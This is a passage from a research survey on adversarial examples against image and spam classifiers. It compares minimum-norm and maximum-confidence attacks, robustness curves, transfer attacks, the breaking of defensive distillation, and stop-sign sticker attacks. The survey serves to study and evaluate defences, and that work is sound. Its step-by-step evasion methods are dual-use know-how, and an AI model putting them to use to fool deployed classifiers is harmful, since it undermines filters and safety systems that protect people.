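   - If no perturbation has worked yet, estimate how far away the boundary is and set ε = ‖δ‖p + L/‖∇L‖q. This is the least-distance formula for a linear classifier, applied to the slope at the current point.
   - If an earlier perturbation worked but the current one doesn't, increase ε by a small fraction γ.
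   - If the current perturbation works, save it if it is the smallest so far. Then reduce ε by the fraction γ, or to the size of the smallest success if that is lower.
3. Move the perturbation a step against the gradient, towards an error.
4. If the result exceeds the budget, bring it back within ε. In L0, for example, this means keeping the ε largest changes and undoing the rest.
5. Undo any change that takes a pixel outside its valid range.

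Both γ and the step length shrink as the attack proceeds, so the point crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller moves. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked.

As an invented example, let a model have one feature, x, with L = 9 − x². At the starting point, x = 1, L is 8. The boundary is at x = 3, so the least distance is 2. The slope at the starting point is −2, so the first estimate of the budget ε is 8/2 = 4, which takes x to 5, past the boundary. If γ is 0.3 and each step is long enough to use the whole budget, ε falls to 2.8, which still crosses the boundary, and then to 1.96, which doesn't. It then rises to about 2.55, which crosses the boundary again. As γ shrinks, the successful perturbations get closer to 2.

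Each round of FMN includes a step from a maximum-confidence attack like that of Biggio et al. (2013), but FMN keeps changing the perturbation budget and reports the smallest one at which the attack succeeded.

Other minimum-norm attacks search differently. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the margin by which the model scores the right class above the others, and repeats the search to find the best weight for each input. DeepFool treats the boundary as flat, steps to it, and stops as soon as the label changes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, which also treats the boundary as flat but pulls each step towards the original input and keeps going after its first success. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) replace the L0 count with a smooth approximation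 and repeatedly reset the smallest changes to zero. With this method, they fooled one hardened network by altering a median of 11 of the 3,072 values in an image.

The choice of attack can greatly change the measurement. For one MNIST network, Pintor and colleagues recorded the L1 size of the smallest perturbation each attack found for each image. The median was 109.4 with FAB and 1.96 with FMN, although they had tuned both attacks separately for every image. In L2, an older attack found a smaller median distance than FMN on the same network (0.79 compared with 0.94).

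### From least distances to a robustness curve

If the attack is optimal, one least distance per input is enough to draw the whole robustness curve. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x. The model withstands a budget of ε on x exactly when d(x) is greater than ε, so

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (total number of inputs)

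An input that the model gets wrong from the start has d(x) = 0. (Ties depend on the label at the boundary itself. The spam filter in the background section still blocks a message there, so a message with d(x) exactly equal to ε would survive.)

Suppose an attack on five images gives least distances of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4.

| Budget ε | Least distances above ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
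| 0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.9, 1.4 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 1.4 | none | 0% |

Each image adds a fifth to the curve's height until the budget reaches that image's least distance, so the area under the curve is the average least distance, here 0.62.

Now suppose the attack misses the smallest perturbation for the third image and reports 0.8 instead of 0.5. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.6 would be measured as 60% instead of 40%. Such errors can only overstate the model's robustness, because every perturbation that an attack reports does change the label.

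A maximum-confidence attack gives only one point on the curve, so researchers have to run it again for each new budget. Croce and Hein compared FAB with projected gradient descent (PGD), a popular attack of this kind, on 1,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. With 100 restarts per image, PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets in L2 or L-infinity, while FAB took 12,093 seconds for all budgets. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images the model had already misclassified at a smaller budget.

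### How good the measurements are

Nobody knows the true minimum distances for large networks, so researchers compare attacks with one another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AttackBench, which tested 102 attacks on nine networks using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each image, AttackBench keeps the smallest perturbation any attack found. These perturbations give the lowest robustness curve so far for that network. An attack scores 100% for optimality if its curve matches the lowest one, and loses points according to the area between the two.

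Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A researcher using the second library could have greatly overestimated a network's robustness.

The largest recent study, from July 2026, combines several attacks. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks trained to resist perturbations, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. They used 17 networks to work out how to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks, then checked the result on the other 13. They compared the results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard runs at a single perturbation budget.

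With 12,000 queries per image, the combined attacks matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 networks in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity. At the single budgets for which users normally run AutoAttack, they matched or beat it on 10 networks in L1, all 13 in L2 and only 5 in L-infinity, where AutoAttack's average lead was just 0.2 percentage points.

The curves also show that a network's ranking depends on the budget. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the budget varied. In L-infinity, all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two. The ranking also depends on the norm. One CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity perturbations ranked first in that norm but 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2.

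Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by ranking networks on the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by that of an ideal network, whose least distance for each image is the largest among the networks in the study. But area gives every budget equal weight, which is also a choice. They point out that two networks can have similar areas when one is better against small perturbations and the other against large ones, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

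This is a problem for anyone who wants the distance to describe only the model. Someone who knew an attacker's costs could use them to choose a norm and a range of budgets. Sensor precision justifies L-infinity, but only for changes smaller than one brightness level, and the standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is eight levels. For larger changes, researchers have to rely on the judgment that the label stays the same, which may hold equally well in several norms. The model's minimum distance is different in each norm, and there is no reason to prefer one without some further purpose.

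The measurements also depend on which attacks and networks the researchers include, and a better attack could lower any of the curves. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which they warn may give inaccurate results for networks whose gradients are misleading or missing.

### Why study the worst case if there is no attacker?

Without an attacker, it is less clear why the worst perturbation should matter, since camera noise, for example, isn't chosen to do the most harm. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) distinguishes two uses of adversarial attacks. In security, researchers assume that somebody deliberately alters the input. In safety, they often use the same attacks to judge how a model will cope with random disturbances, and Rossolini argues that the attacks are a poor guide to this.

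Rossolini first compared attacks with random search. He tried up to 700,000 random perturbations of the same size on each image and counted a failure if any of them fooled the network. The failure rate was still well below that of the attacks, except at large budgets.

A linear classifier shows why the gap is so wide. A perturbation of L2 length r changes the score by r‖w‖₂ in the worst direction, but typically by only r‖w‖₂/√n in a random direction, where n is the number of features. With 784 pixels, random noise has to be about 28 times as large to have the same effect.

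Rossolini then mixed the direction that an attack had found with random noise and rescaled the result to the size of the original perturbation. The share of these mixtures that fool the network shows whether the attack found a broad region of errors or a narrow one. PGD fooled the network more often than the simpler fast gradient sign method, but the errors it found were less typical. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 20 steps of PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but only 1.5% of the mixtures did. The fast gradient sign method fooled it on 92.9% of images, and 9.4% of its mixtures succeeded.

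These percentages depend on how much noise goes into the mixture. At the setting Rossolini chose for ImageNet, only about 5% of an L2 perturbation's length lies along the direction of the attack, so most of the mixtures would fail even against a linear classifier. The comparison between attacks is more informative than the percentages.

His results also show that success at one budget can hide differences between networks. He tested four networks, and PGD fooled each of them on at least 99.7% of images. With an attack he designed to find broader regions of errors, the share of successful mixtures ranged from 4.5% to 14.8% across the networks. The problem arises partly from using a single budget at which every network fails. Comparing the smallest perturbations that fool each network might have separated them, though not necessarily in the order of their resistance to noise.

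Rossolini recommends that researchers keep using attacks and add measurements like his own. A stronger defence of the least distance is that it provides a one-way guarantee. If an image's true least distance is greater than ε, no perturbation of size ε can fool the model, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty sensor. A small least distance proves much less, since the model may fail in one direction and be safe in nearly all the others.

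Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know whether a network had learned a smooth function, not how often it would fail. A single nearby exception is enough to show that the network hadn't learned one. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly that a network can score well on test data without having learned the concepts that determine the correct label. The rarity of the exceptions doesn't refute either claim.

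### From measuring a model to claims about security

Many later papers use the minimum distance to measure a model but justify the work on security grounds. Croce and Hein begin by saying that the success of attacks casts doubt on whether networks are safe to use in the real world. They then define the problem as finding the smallest perturbation in the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, without asking whether anything in the real world limits perturbations in those norms.

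In the *σ-zero* paper, Cinà, Villani and colleagues combine the two readings in one sentence, writing that L0 attacks offer "a different and relevant threat model" and a different understanding of how the network works internally. The claim about understanding the network needs only the measurement. The threat model is relevant only if some attackers can change a few pixel values as much as they like but can't change many.

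In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues describe attacks as tools for assessing resistance to "external malicious users", and they connect robustness testing to the European Union's AI Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. They warn that a model that passes a weak test may still be easy to fool with a better attack. They are right, and their APGD figures show how weak a test can be. But even a perfect test would show only that no perturbation below a certain size works, not that a malicious user has to stay below that size. Gilmer and colleagues had already challenged that assumption in 2018.

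If a tiny perturbation fools a model, the model is vulnerable to anyone who can find and apply it, however much effort that takes. Large least distances show that a model is secure only if larger perturbations are impossible for the attacker, take too much effort, or are likely to reveal the attack. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tried to build this into the distance by asking that it reflect effort. FMN, *σ-zero*, AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers*, which Biggio also co-authored, use the standard norms. They measure the attack's effort, if at all, by the computing it needs, such as running time or queries to the model.

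## The case for an attacker who spends the whole budget

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli argued that minimum-norm attacks are a poor test of security before they helped write several of the later papers on them. In their history of the field, they name one main misconception about evasion attacks, that "adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed". They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying the instability of neural networks rather than a system's security against an attacker.

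Biggio and Roli start from the set of changes that the attacker is able to make. Suppose a spammer can alter ten words before her advertisement stops making sense. Altering six instead of ten gains her nothing, whereas a message that looks clearly legitimate to the filter is safer than one that barely passes. They therefore think it more reasonable to assume that she makes the error as confident as she can, which is the maximum-confidence attack. For a classifier with several classes, they write it as

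maximise (highest score of any wrong class − score of the true class) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label maximises the gap between that label's score and the highest score among the other labels. With two classes, this is the same problem as in Biggio et al. (2013).

### A margin against a moving threshold

Biggio and colleagues had already objected in 2013 that attacks which only just cross the boundary are "easily thwarted" by a slight adjustment of the threshold. In the filter with two features, for example, the weights are (3, 4), the message starts at g = 10, and each unit of L2 distance in the best direction lowers g by 5. If the defender moves the threshold from 0 to −1, the filter blocks every message with g of −1 or more.

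| L2 size of the change | g after the change | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | blocked | blocked |
| 2.01 | −0.05 | passes | blocked |
| 2.21 | −1.05 | passes | passes |
| 3 | −5 | passes | passes |

The new threshold catches the minimum-norm attacker, who stops just beyond 2, but not the attacker who uses her full budget of 3 and reaches −5. To stop both, the defender would have to move the threshold to −5.

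"Easily" is a little strong, because moving the threshold makes the filter block any legitimate message that scores between −1 and 0. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 0.5%, and a defender with such a limit can lower the threshold only slightly.

If the attacker knows the new threshold, she needs a change of just over 11/5 = 2.2 to evade it, only 10% more than before. The adjustment therefore stops messages she has already sent, or an attacker who doesn't know about it, but barely hinders one who can look at the new filter and try again. The extra margin is useful because the attacker is unsure which classifier she will face.

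### Attacking one model to fool another

An attacker who can't see the classifier faces the same uncertainty, because they have to attack a substitute and hope the attack transfers to the real one.

Suppose the spammer's substitute has weights (4, 3), the real filter has weights (3, 4), and both give her message a score of 10. The best direction against the substitute is (−0.8, −0.6), and each unit of distance in that direction lowers the substitute's score by 5 and the real score by 4.8. The smallest change that takes the message to the substitute's boundary has length 2. It lowers the real score by 9.6, to 0.4, so the real filter still blocks the message. A change of length 3 in the same direction lowers the real score to −4.4, and the message passes.

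Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the general formula. For an L2 budget of ε, and treating both models as roughly linear near the input,

increase in the real model's loss = ε × (length of its gradient) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. In the example, the loss is −g, the gradient has length 5 and cos θ is 0.96, so a budget of 3 lowers g by 3 × 5 × 0.96 = 14.4. A poor substitute model gives a small cos θ, which the attacker can offset with a larger ε.

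They tested transfer on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. For the digits, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each substitute on 5,900 different ones, then altered 1,000 test digits with L2 budgets of up to 5. They repeated this ten times. For the malware, they used about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps and kept the 5,000 most informative features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attack could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove any. The attacker could not query the target in either experiment.

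Demontis and colleagues attacked five kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version, and tested the altered inputs on all of them and on random forests. The simpler version of each kind was the better substitute for the target classifier, and the differences were statistically significant on both datasets (p ≤ 0.02). On the digits, simple substitutes worked about as well when trained on only a fifth of the data.

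Attacks on the simpler models also needed larger perturbations. A complex model's score changes abruptly, so an attack finds an error close to the starting point, but that error is often specific to that model. An attacker who chose the substitute that the smallest change could fool would therefore tend to choose one whose attacks transfer poorly to other models.

Demontis and colleagues used only maximum-confidence attacks in this experiment, so it doesn't compare them with minimum-norm attacks. They reasoned that researchers already widely accepted that more confident errors transfer better, and cited other work to support this.

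*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives more direct evidence on the size of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool one network, kept the ones that succeeded, and counted how many also fooled a second network with the same design but a different random start. The budget was an L-infinity limit, measured in brightness levels out of 255. Raising it from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the first network by less than 1%, so the extra eight levels helped little if the attacker had full access to that network. The number that also fooled the second network rose by more than 20%. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker without access to the target has an incentive to use a larger budget.

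Other results from Kurakin and colleagues complicate the advice to push an error as far as possible. At a budget of 16, they compared the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, with an attack that takes many small steps towards the label the network considers least likely. The many-step attack fooled the network it was made on for at least 99% of images, compared with 62 to 70% for the one-step attack. But 47 to 59% of the one-step attack's successful images also fooled another network, compared with only 9 to 15% of the many-step attack's. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step attack may overfit to the network it was made on, though they didn't study this further. They also measured only how often each attack succeeded, not how confident the errors were. Still, the result suggests that an attack can succeed against a substitute by exploiting peculiarities the target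 doesn't share. Biggio and colleagues had added their mimicry term in 2013 partly for this reason.

### Defences that had held

Biggio and Roli also point to defences that looked secure until someone tried attacks that made the model err with higher confidence. The best-known case is defensive distillation, from 2016. The defender trains one network, uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, and deploys the second. During training, both networks divide their final scores by a constant called the temperature, often 100, before turning them into probabilities. The second network skips this division once it is deployed.

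Defensive distillation did well in early tests. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that it reduced the harm from the fast gradient sign method and from an attack that alters a few pixels at a time.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the attacks were failing because of rounding. Training at a temperature of 100 makes the network's final scores about 100 times larger, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though misclassified inputs are still nearby. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then produced the label they wanted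 on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then broke the defence in two further ways. Their new minimum-norm attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity all succeeded on every image. They also made high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and showed that these transferred to the distilled one. They proposed checking for such transfer as a simple test of any future defence.

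Biggio and Roli cite this work, and a 2017 paper in which the same two researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, as evidence that maximum-confidence attacks are better suited to security testing. The evidence from distillation is mixed. DeepFool and the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which both look for small perturbations, failed against it because of the rounding, but better minimum-norm attacks broke the defence for anyone who had the network. The high-confidence examples also made an attack possible for someone who didn't have it.

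A robot-vision experiment that Biggio and Roli describe supports their argument more clearly. They and their colleagues attacked the system that the humanoid robot iCub used to recognise 28 household objects. One version of the system refused to label any image whose internal features lay too far from those of the training images. This defence worked when the attacker's L2 budget was small. With a larger budget, an image of a laundry detergent could be altered to have the same internal features as a cup, so the system did not reject it, though a person would still have seen detergent. A researcher who tested the protected version with the smallest changes that fooled the unprotected one could easily have concluded that rejection works.

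Biggio and Roli argue more broadly that a defender learns very little from resisting an attack designed for a different target. They cite a PDF malware detector from 2013 whose designers could evade it with only 0.025% of their malicious files. The designers credited this resistance to the detector's curved boundary, but their attack was in effect built for linear classifiers. The designers later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

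### Averages and curves

Biggio and Roli also claim that running a maximum-confidence attack at a series of budgets gives a whole robustness curve that shows a defender how much accuracy falls if the perturbation stays below ε. They write that minimally perturbed examples can only provide guarantees against "an average level of perturbation".

This is a fair criticism of papers that report only an average. The four messages in the background section need L2 changes of at least 0.4, 2, 4 and 6 to evade the spam filter, an average of 3.1. Suppose that on a second filter the minimum is 3.1 for every message. The averages are the same, but if the attacker has a budget of 3, the first filter blocks half of the messages and the second blocks all of them. With a budget of 5, the first blocks a quarter and the second blocks none.

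Carlini and Wagner reported the mean distance and the success rate for each attack. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong label, the mean L2 distance rose with distillation from 1.76 to 2.2 for handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. They judged that distillation had added almost no value. The means don't show whether every CIFAR-10 image had become somewhat harder to attack or a few had become much harder.

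But reporting the average is a choice. The full list of least distances gives the same curve as a maximum-confidence attack if both attacks find the best solution, so the claim fails for any paper that keeps the list. Biggio and Roli have since worked this way themselves in AttackBench, which they co-wrote.

"Guarantee" is also too strong a word for either method. As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound requires a proof.

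The two methods therefore agree about a known classifier, but they differ when the attacker makes her change on one classifier and uses it on another, or on the same one after its owner has adjusted it. A list of minimum distances for the substitute classifier doesn't show how many of those changes will fool the real filter. The change of length 2 in the example above doesn't fool it, since the real score stays at 0.4.

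### The smallest change that still transfers

*HORNET*, a recent reply by Wu, Cinà, Roli and colleagues (2025), accepts that minimum-norm attacks transfer badly but still looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the target when the attacker can only compute attacks on a different, source model. Their method wraps a search around any maximum-confidence attack.

1. Run the attack on the source model with a small budget, and send the result to the target.
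2. If the target still gives the right label, double the budget and try again.
3. Once the target errs, try a budget halfway between the largest failure and the smallest success.
4. Repeat step 3 until the queries run out, and keep the smallest change that worked.

The spammer with the slightly wrong substitute fails with budgets of 1 and 2 and succeeds with 4. She then succeeds with 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and fails with 2.0625. After these eight messages, she has a successful change of length 2.125. Further tries would bring her closer to the limit of 10/4.8, or about 2.083, which is only 4% more than she would need if she knew the filter's weights.

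Wu and colleagues tested the method with 41 attack implementations, in more than 1,700 combinations of attack and models. In one comparison under the L-infinity norm, they used an undefended CIFAR-10 network as the source and four defended networks as targets. Six minimum-norm attacks fooled the targets on 0 to 5.6% of images, while HORNET, using PGD as its inner attack, fooled them on 93.5 to 100%.

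The comparison is unfair to the minimum-norm attacks. HORNET may query the target up to 20 times per image and keep whatever worked, while the minimum-norm attacks get a single try. HORNET may also keep raising its budget until every pixel can take any value, so a high success rate isn't surprising. The experiment confirms that the smallest change that fools one model rarely fools another, as Biggio and Roli would expect. It doesn't show how well a HORNET perturbation would do against a target that the attacker had never queried.

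HORNET's attacks are also still vulnerable to a change in the threshold. Its search looks for the smallest change that evades the target, so it ends just past the target's boundary. The spammer's change of length 2.125 leaves the real score at −0.2, and a defender who moves the threshold to −1 catches her again. She would have to repeat the search, which takes more queries, whereas the change of length 3 would still have evaded the filter.

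Wu and colleagues want small perturbations mainly for stealth, since people may notice large ones. They also say that their measures reflect the attacker's effort, but finding a smaller perturbation takes more computing time, because each query in the search runs the whole inner attack again. Most of the benefit came within five to seven queries. An attacker who didn't mind a larger change could skip the search and run one attack at the largest budget she could tolerate.

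### A ceiling instead of a price

Biggio and Roli's attacker still has limits. Malicious code has to keep working after she alters it, and spam has to stay readable. Cost can also set a limit, as Biggio et al. (2013) suggested when they asked that the distance reflect effort or cost. Biggio and Roli drop the attacker's preference for lower-cost changes among those within her limits. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, the cost is zero for every change up to d_max and infinite beyond it.

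Spending the whole budget suits an attacker who adds keywords to a PDF, if the fiftieth keyword is no harder to add than the first and the file still opens. It suits a spammer less well if each altered word loses her some sales. Those lost sales are a reason to change fewer words, though she also has a reason to change more if she is unsure of the filter.

An invented example shows how these can balance. Suppose the spammer faces the filter with weights (3, 4), and her estimate of her score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Getting through is worth 10 to her, and each unit of L2 distance reduces her payoff by 2.

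| L2 size of the change | Estimated g | Chance of passing | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2.4 | −2 | 84% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.7 | −3.5 | 96% | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | −5 | 99% | 6 | 3.9 |

The attacker's best choice is a change of about 2.7, between the smallest change that might work and the largest she could make. If she knew the filter exactly, she would stop just past 2. If changes cost her nothing up to a limit of 3, she would go to 3. If each unit cost 4 instead of 2, she would do better to leave the message unchanged.

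## The case that attackers need not keep changes small

Biggio and Roli's attacker may change an input as much as she likes up to a fixed distance from the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether real attackers have such a limit. They criticise papers that propose defences against small perturbations and give security as the reason, and find that well over fifty of these papers follow the same "standard rules". Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong.

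Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped to establish those rules in his 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy. He disagreed with his four co-authors on some points, which their joint paper records.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether the attacker chooses the starting point and what conditions the final input must meet.

| Attacker | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
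|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | given to her | nobody can tell the input from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | given to her | the content survives | streaming a pay-per-view match |
| Non-suspicious input | her choice | it looks or sounds genuine | a disguise that guards will accept |
| Content-constrained input | her choice | it carries a payload | image spam, malware |
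| Unconstrained input | her choice | none | unlocking a stolen phone |

A pay-per-view pirate wants to stream a boxing match to people who haven't paid for it, and a copyright filter compares her stream with the official one. She has to show the same match, but she can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, and her viewers will tolerate this because they want to see the fight. Pirates already use such tricks, and some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos.

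Image spammers have even more freedom because they compose the whole picture themselves, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Malware authors likewise control the entire program and only need it to do its damage. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the face-recognition camera, since nobody is watching. Hackers have already got past the face lock on the iPhone X.

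The non-suspicious attacker is more hypothetical. Suppose cameras look for a group of people banned from a building, while guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the banned faces. To get someone inside, the group can send any member in any disguise that passes for a real, uncovered face. The guards have never seen the wearer's own face, so it doesn't matter to them how much the disguise changes it.

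Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and found none. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, because they can deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works will use a visible one or start from a different input.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it can be a large perturbation in every norm. In the extreme case of a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, the shift swaps black and white at every pixel. Two images can also be at the same L2 distance from an original when one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

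These points weaken concealment as a reason for studying small changes, but they do little to weaken the argument from attacker cost, which never required the changes to be invisible. A spammer who misspells "prize" doesn't mind if readers notice, as long as they still buy.

Attacker cost can also matter within the five categories, because they define which inputs an attacker can use but not which she would prefer. A pirate who crops out a third of the boxing ring still has a watchable stream, but perhaps a smaller audience. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that content preservation is a matter of degree and call for better ways to measure it.

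### The stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. The best-known demonstration is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which used black and white stickers on a real sign. The classifier gave the intended wrong label to every image taken in the lab and to 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

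The stickers are easy to see, so they fit the standard rules only if they count as a small change in L0. Even so, Gilmer and colleagues think the attack is needlessly difficult. An attacker must know enough machine learning to design the stickers, which may not work on a particular car's system. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down requires no such knowledge and works in any light and from any angle. The paper includes a photograph of a fallen stop sign to show that this "attack" already happens.

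This part of the critique does affect the cost argument. Removing a sign changes the image far more, measured in pixels, than putting a few stickers on it, but it costs the attacker less. The smallest change can be the most expensive attack because the attacker has to find it as well as make it. The cost functions of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek leave out the cost of finding it.

Strictly speaking, knocking down the sign is not an evasion attack. A classifier that reports no stop sign when none is standing has made no mistake. But the attacker wants a crash, not a mislabelled image, and she will compare every way of causing one. If a bag costs $1, a defence that raises the price of the sticker attack from $1,000 to $2,000 makes no difference to her. (These prices are invented. Gilmer and colleagues give none, and describe their scenarios as sketches.)

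Stickers could serve an attacker better than knocking the sign down. A road crew will probably replace a fallen sign quickly but might leave a defaced one for months. An attacker with a design that fooled every car could also reuse it on thousands of signs for little more than the cost of printing.

Later evidence casts doubt on such reuse. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs against four commercial car models from leading US brands. They computed the attacks on publicly available sign-recognition models because manufacturers keep their own secret. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The reproduced attacks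 did about as well as the originals or better on the academic models, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the explanation is that once the system in a commercial car has detected a sign, it typically keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, the stickers therefore have to work every time the car might detect it. If they worked 84.8% of the time and the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign, they would hide it only about 19% of the time. Successive video frames are not independent, so the true figure could be higher. The memory does not help if the sign fell before the car arrived.

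But at least one of the attacks was completely reliable against one function of a particular car, and an attacker who cared only about that car might find the attack worth the effort.

Gilmer and colleagues make similar comparisons for other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets could craft a licence plate that software misreads, but misreadings lead to human review, so she would do better with a spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs. An intruder who must impersonate a particular employee would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses that fool the camera but not the guard. A cheque forger gains little from a cheque that only the machine misreads, because the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the image doesn't match. In each case a person may check the result, so the attacker has to deceive people about the facts, not merely hide her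 changes.

### Attacks with no perturbation

In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs, without changing them, until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed is open to this attack, because all of them make some errors on ordinary test data. Many make more of these errors than an undefended model, so they are easier to attack in this way.

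Mu and Gilmer (2019) report in *MNIST-C* that an undefended network got 0.78% of ordinary handwritten test digits wrong, while a network of a different design, trained to resist perturbations, got 1.6% wrong. Someone submitting random digits would need about 128 tries on average to fool the first and about 63 to fool the second.

The phone app "Not Hotdog" tells users whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling it for fun with such things as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no expertise and no access to the model.

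A robustness curve already includes these errors, but it gives every input equal weight, which suits an attacker who has to work with whatever she receives. If she can choose among starting points that serve her equally well, the relevant figure is

least distance with a free choice = minimum of d(x) over all acceptable x

The four spam messages in the background section needed L2 changes of at least 0.4, 2, 4 and 6, so robust accuracy at a budget of 1 is 75%. A spammer who would be happy to send any of the four can still get through within that budget by picking the first, which needs a change of only 0.4. If she could also send a fifth message that the filter already passes, she would not need to change anything.

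Gilmer and colleagues credit earlier work on spam with distinguishing spammers who need to deliver one particular message from spammers who will settle for any advertisement. Lowd and Meek's cost function describes only the first kind, because it measures distance from a single ideal message. For the second kind, the cost of an attack may depend mostly on how many tries it takes and what happens after a failure, which distance doesn't measure. For example, a social media site might ban a user after one forbidden upload, so even a few tries would add a lot to the attacker's cost.

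An attacker can also search for one of the model's mistakes and then send the same input again and again, as Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. *A Research Agenda* (2019) suggests, as a direction for research, countering this with models that change each time they run, so that an input that worked once may fail the next time.

### Two attacks on a defence for handwritten digits

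To show what the standard rules miss, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defence then known for MNIST digits, a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within that limit.

Gilmer and colleagues replaced the limit on the size of the change with a requirement that the image still clearly show the original digit. They had in mind someone who uploads intimate pictures of another person to harass them. The attacker needs the victim to remain recognisable but doesn't need the change to be small.

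Their first attack alters only the background. It counts a pixel as foreground if it is brighter than 0.7 or within two steps of a pixel that is, and it can change all other pixels by any amount. The defended network's accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read the digits.

The second attack draws a line across the image at a random angle and tries again if the network still gives the right answer. It uses no information about the model or its training data. It needed a median of 6 queries to cause an error.

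Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that neither result contradicts what Madry and colleagues claimed for their network. Carlini and colleagues later proposed as a general rule that researchers can learn something useful from an attack that goes beyond a defence's stated limits, but that such an attack does not break the defence.

The background attack shows that raising the limit on perturbation size wouldn't help. Its perturbations are so large that a ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits, and a classifier can't correctly give them all the same label. The attack also weakens one argument that large changes hurt the attacker. Biggio and colleagues argued that a spammer loses sales as her message becomes less readable, but an attacker can change an image's background as much as she likes without taking anything away from the content.

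Mu and Gilmer later tested MNIST defences on 15 visible alterations that leave a digit readable, including fog, blur, zigzag lines and extra brightness. An undefended network averaged 91.2% accuracy on the altered digits, while three networks trained to resist perturbations averaged 79 to 81%. One of the three fell to 10% on brightened images, where the undefended network scored 97%.

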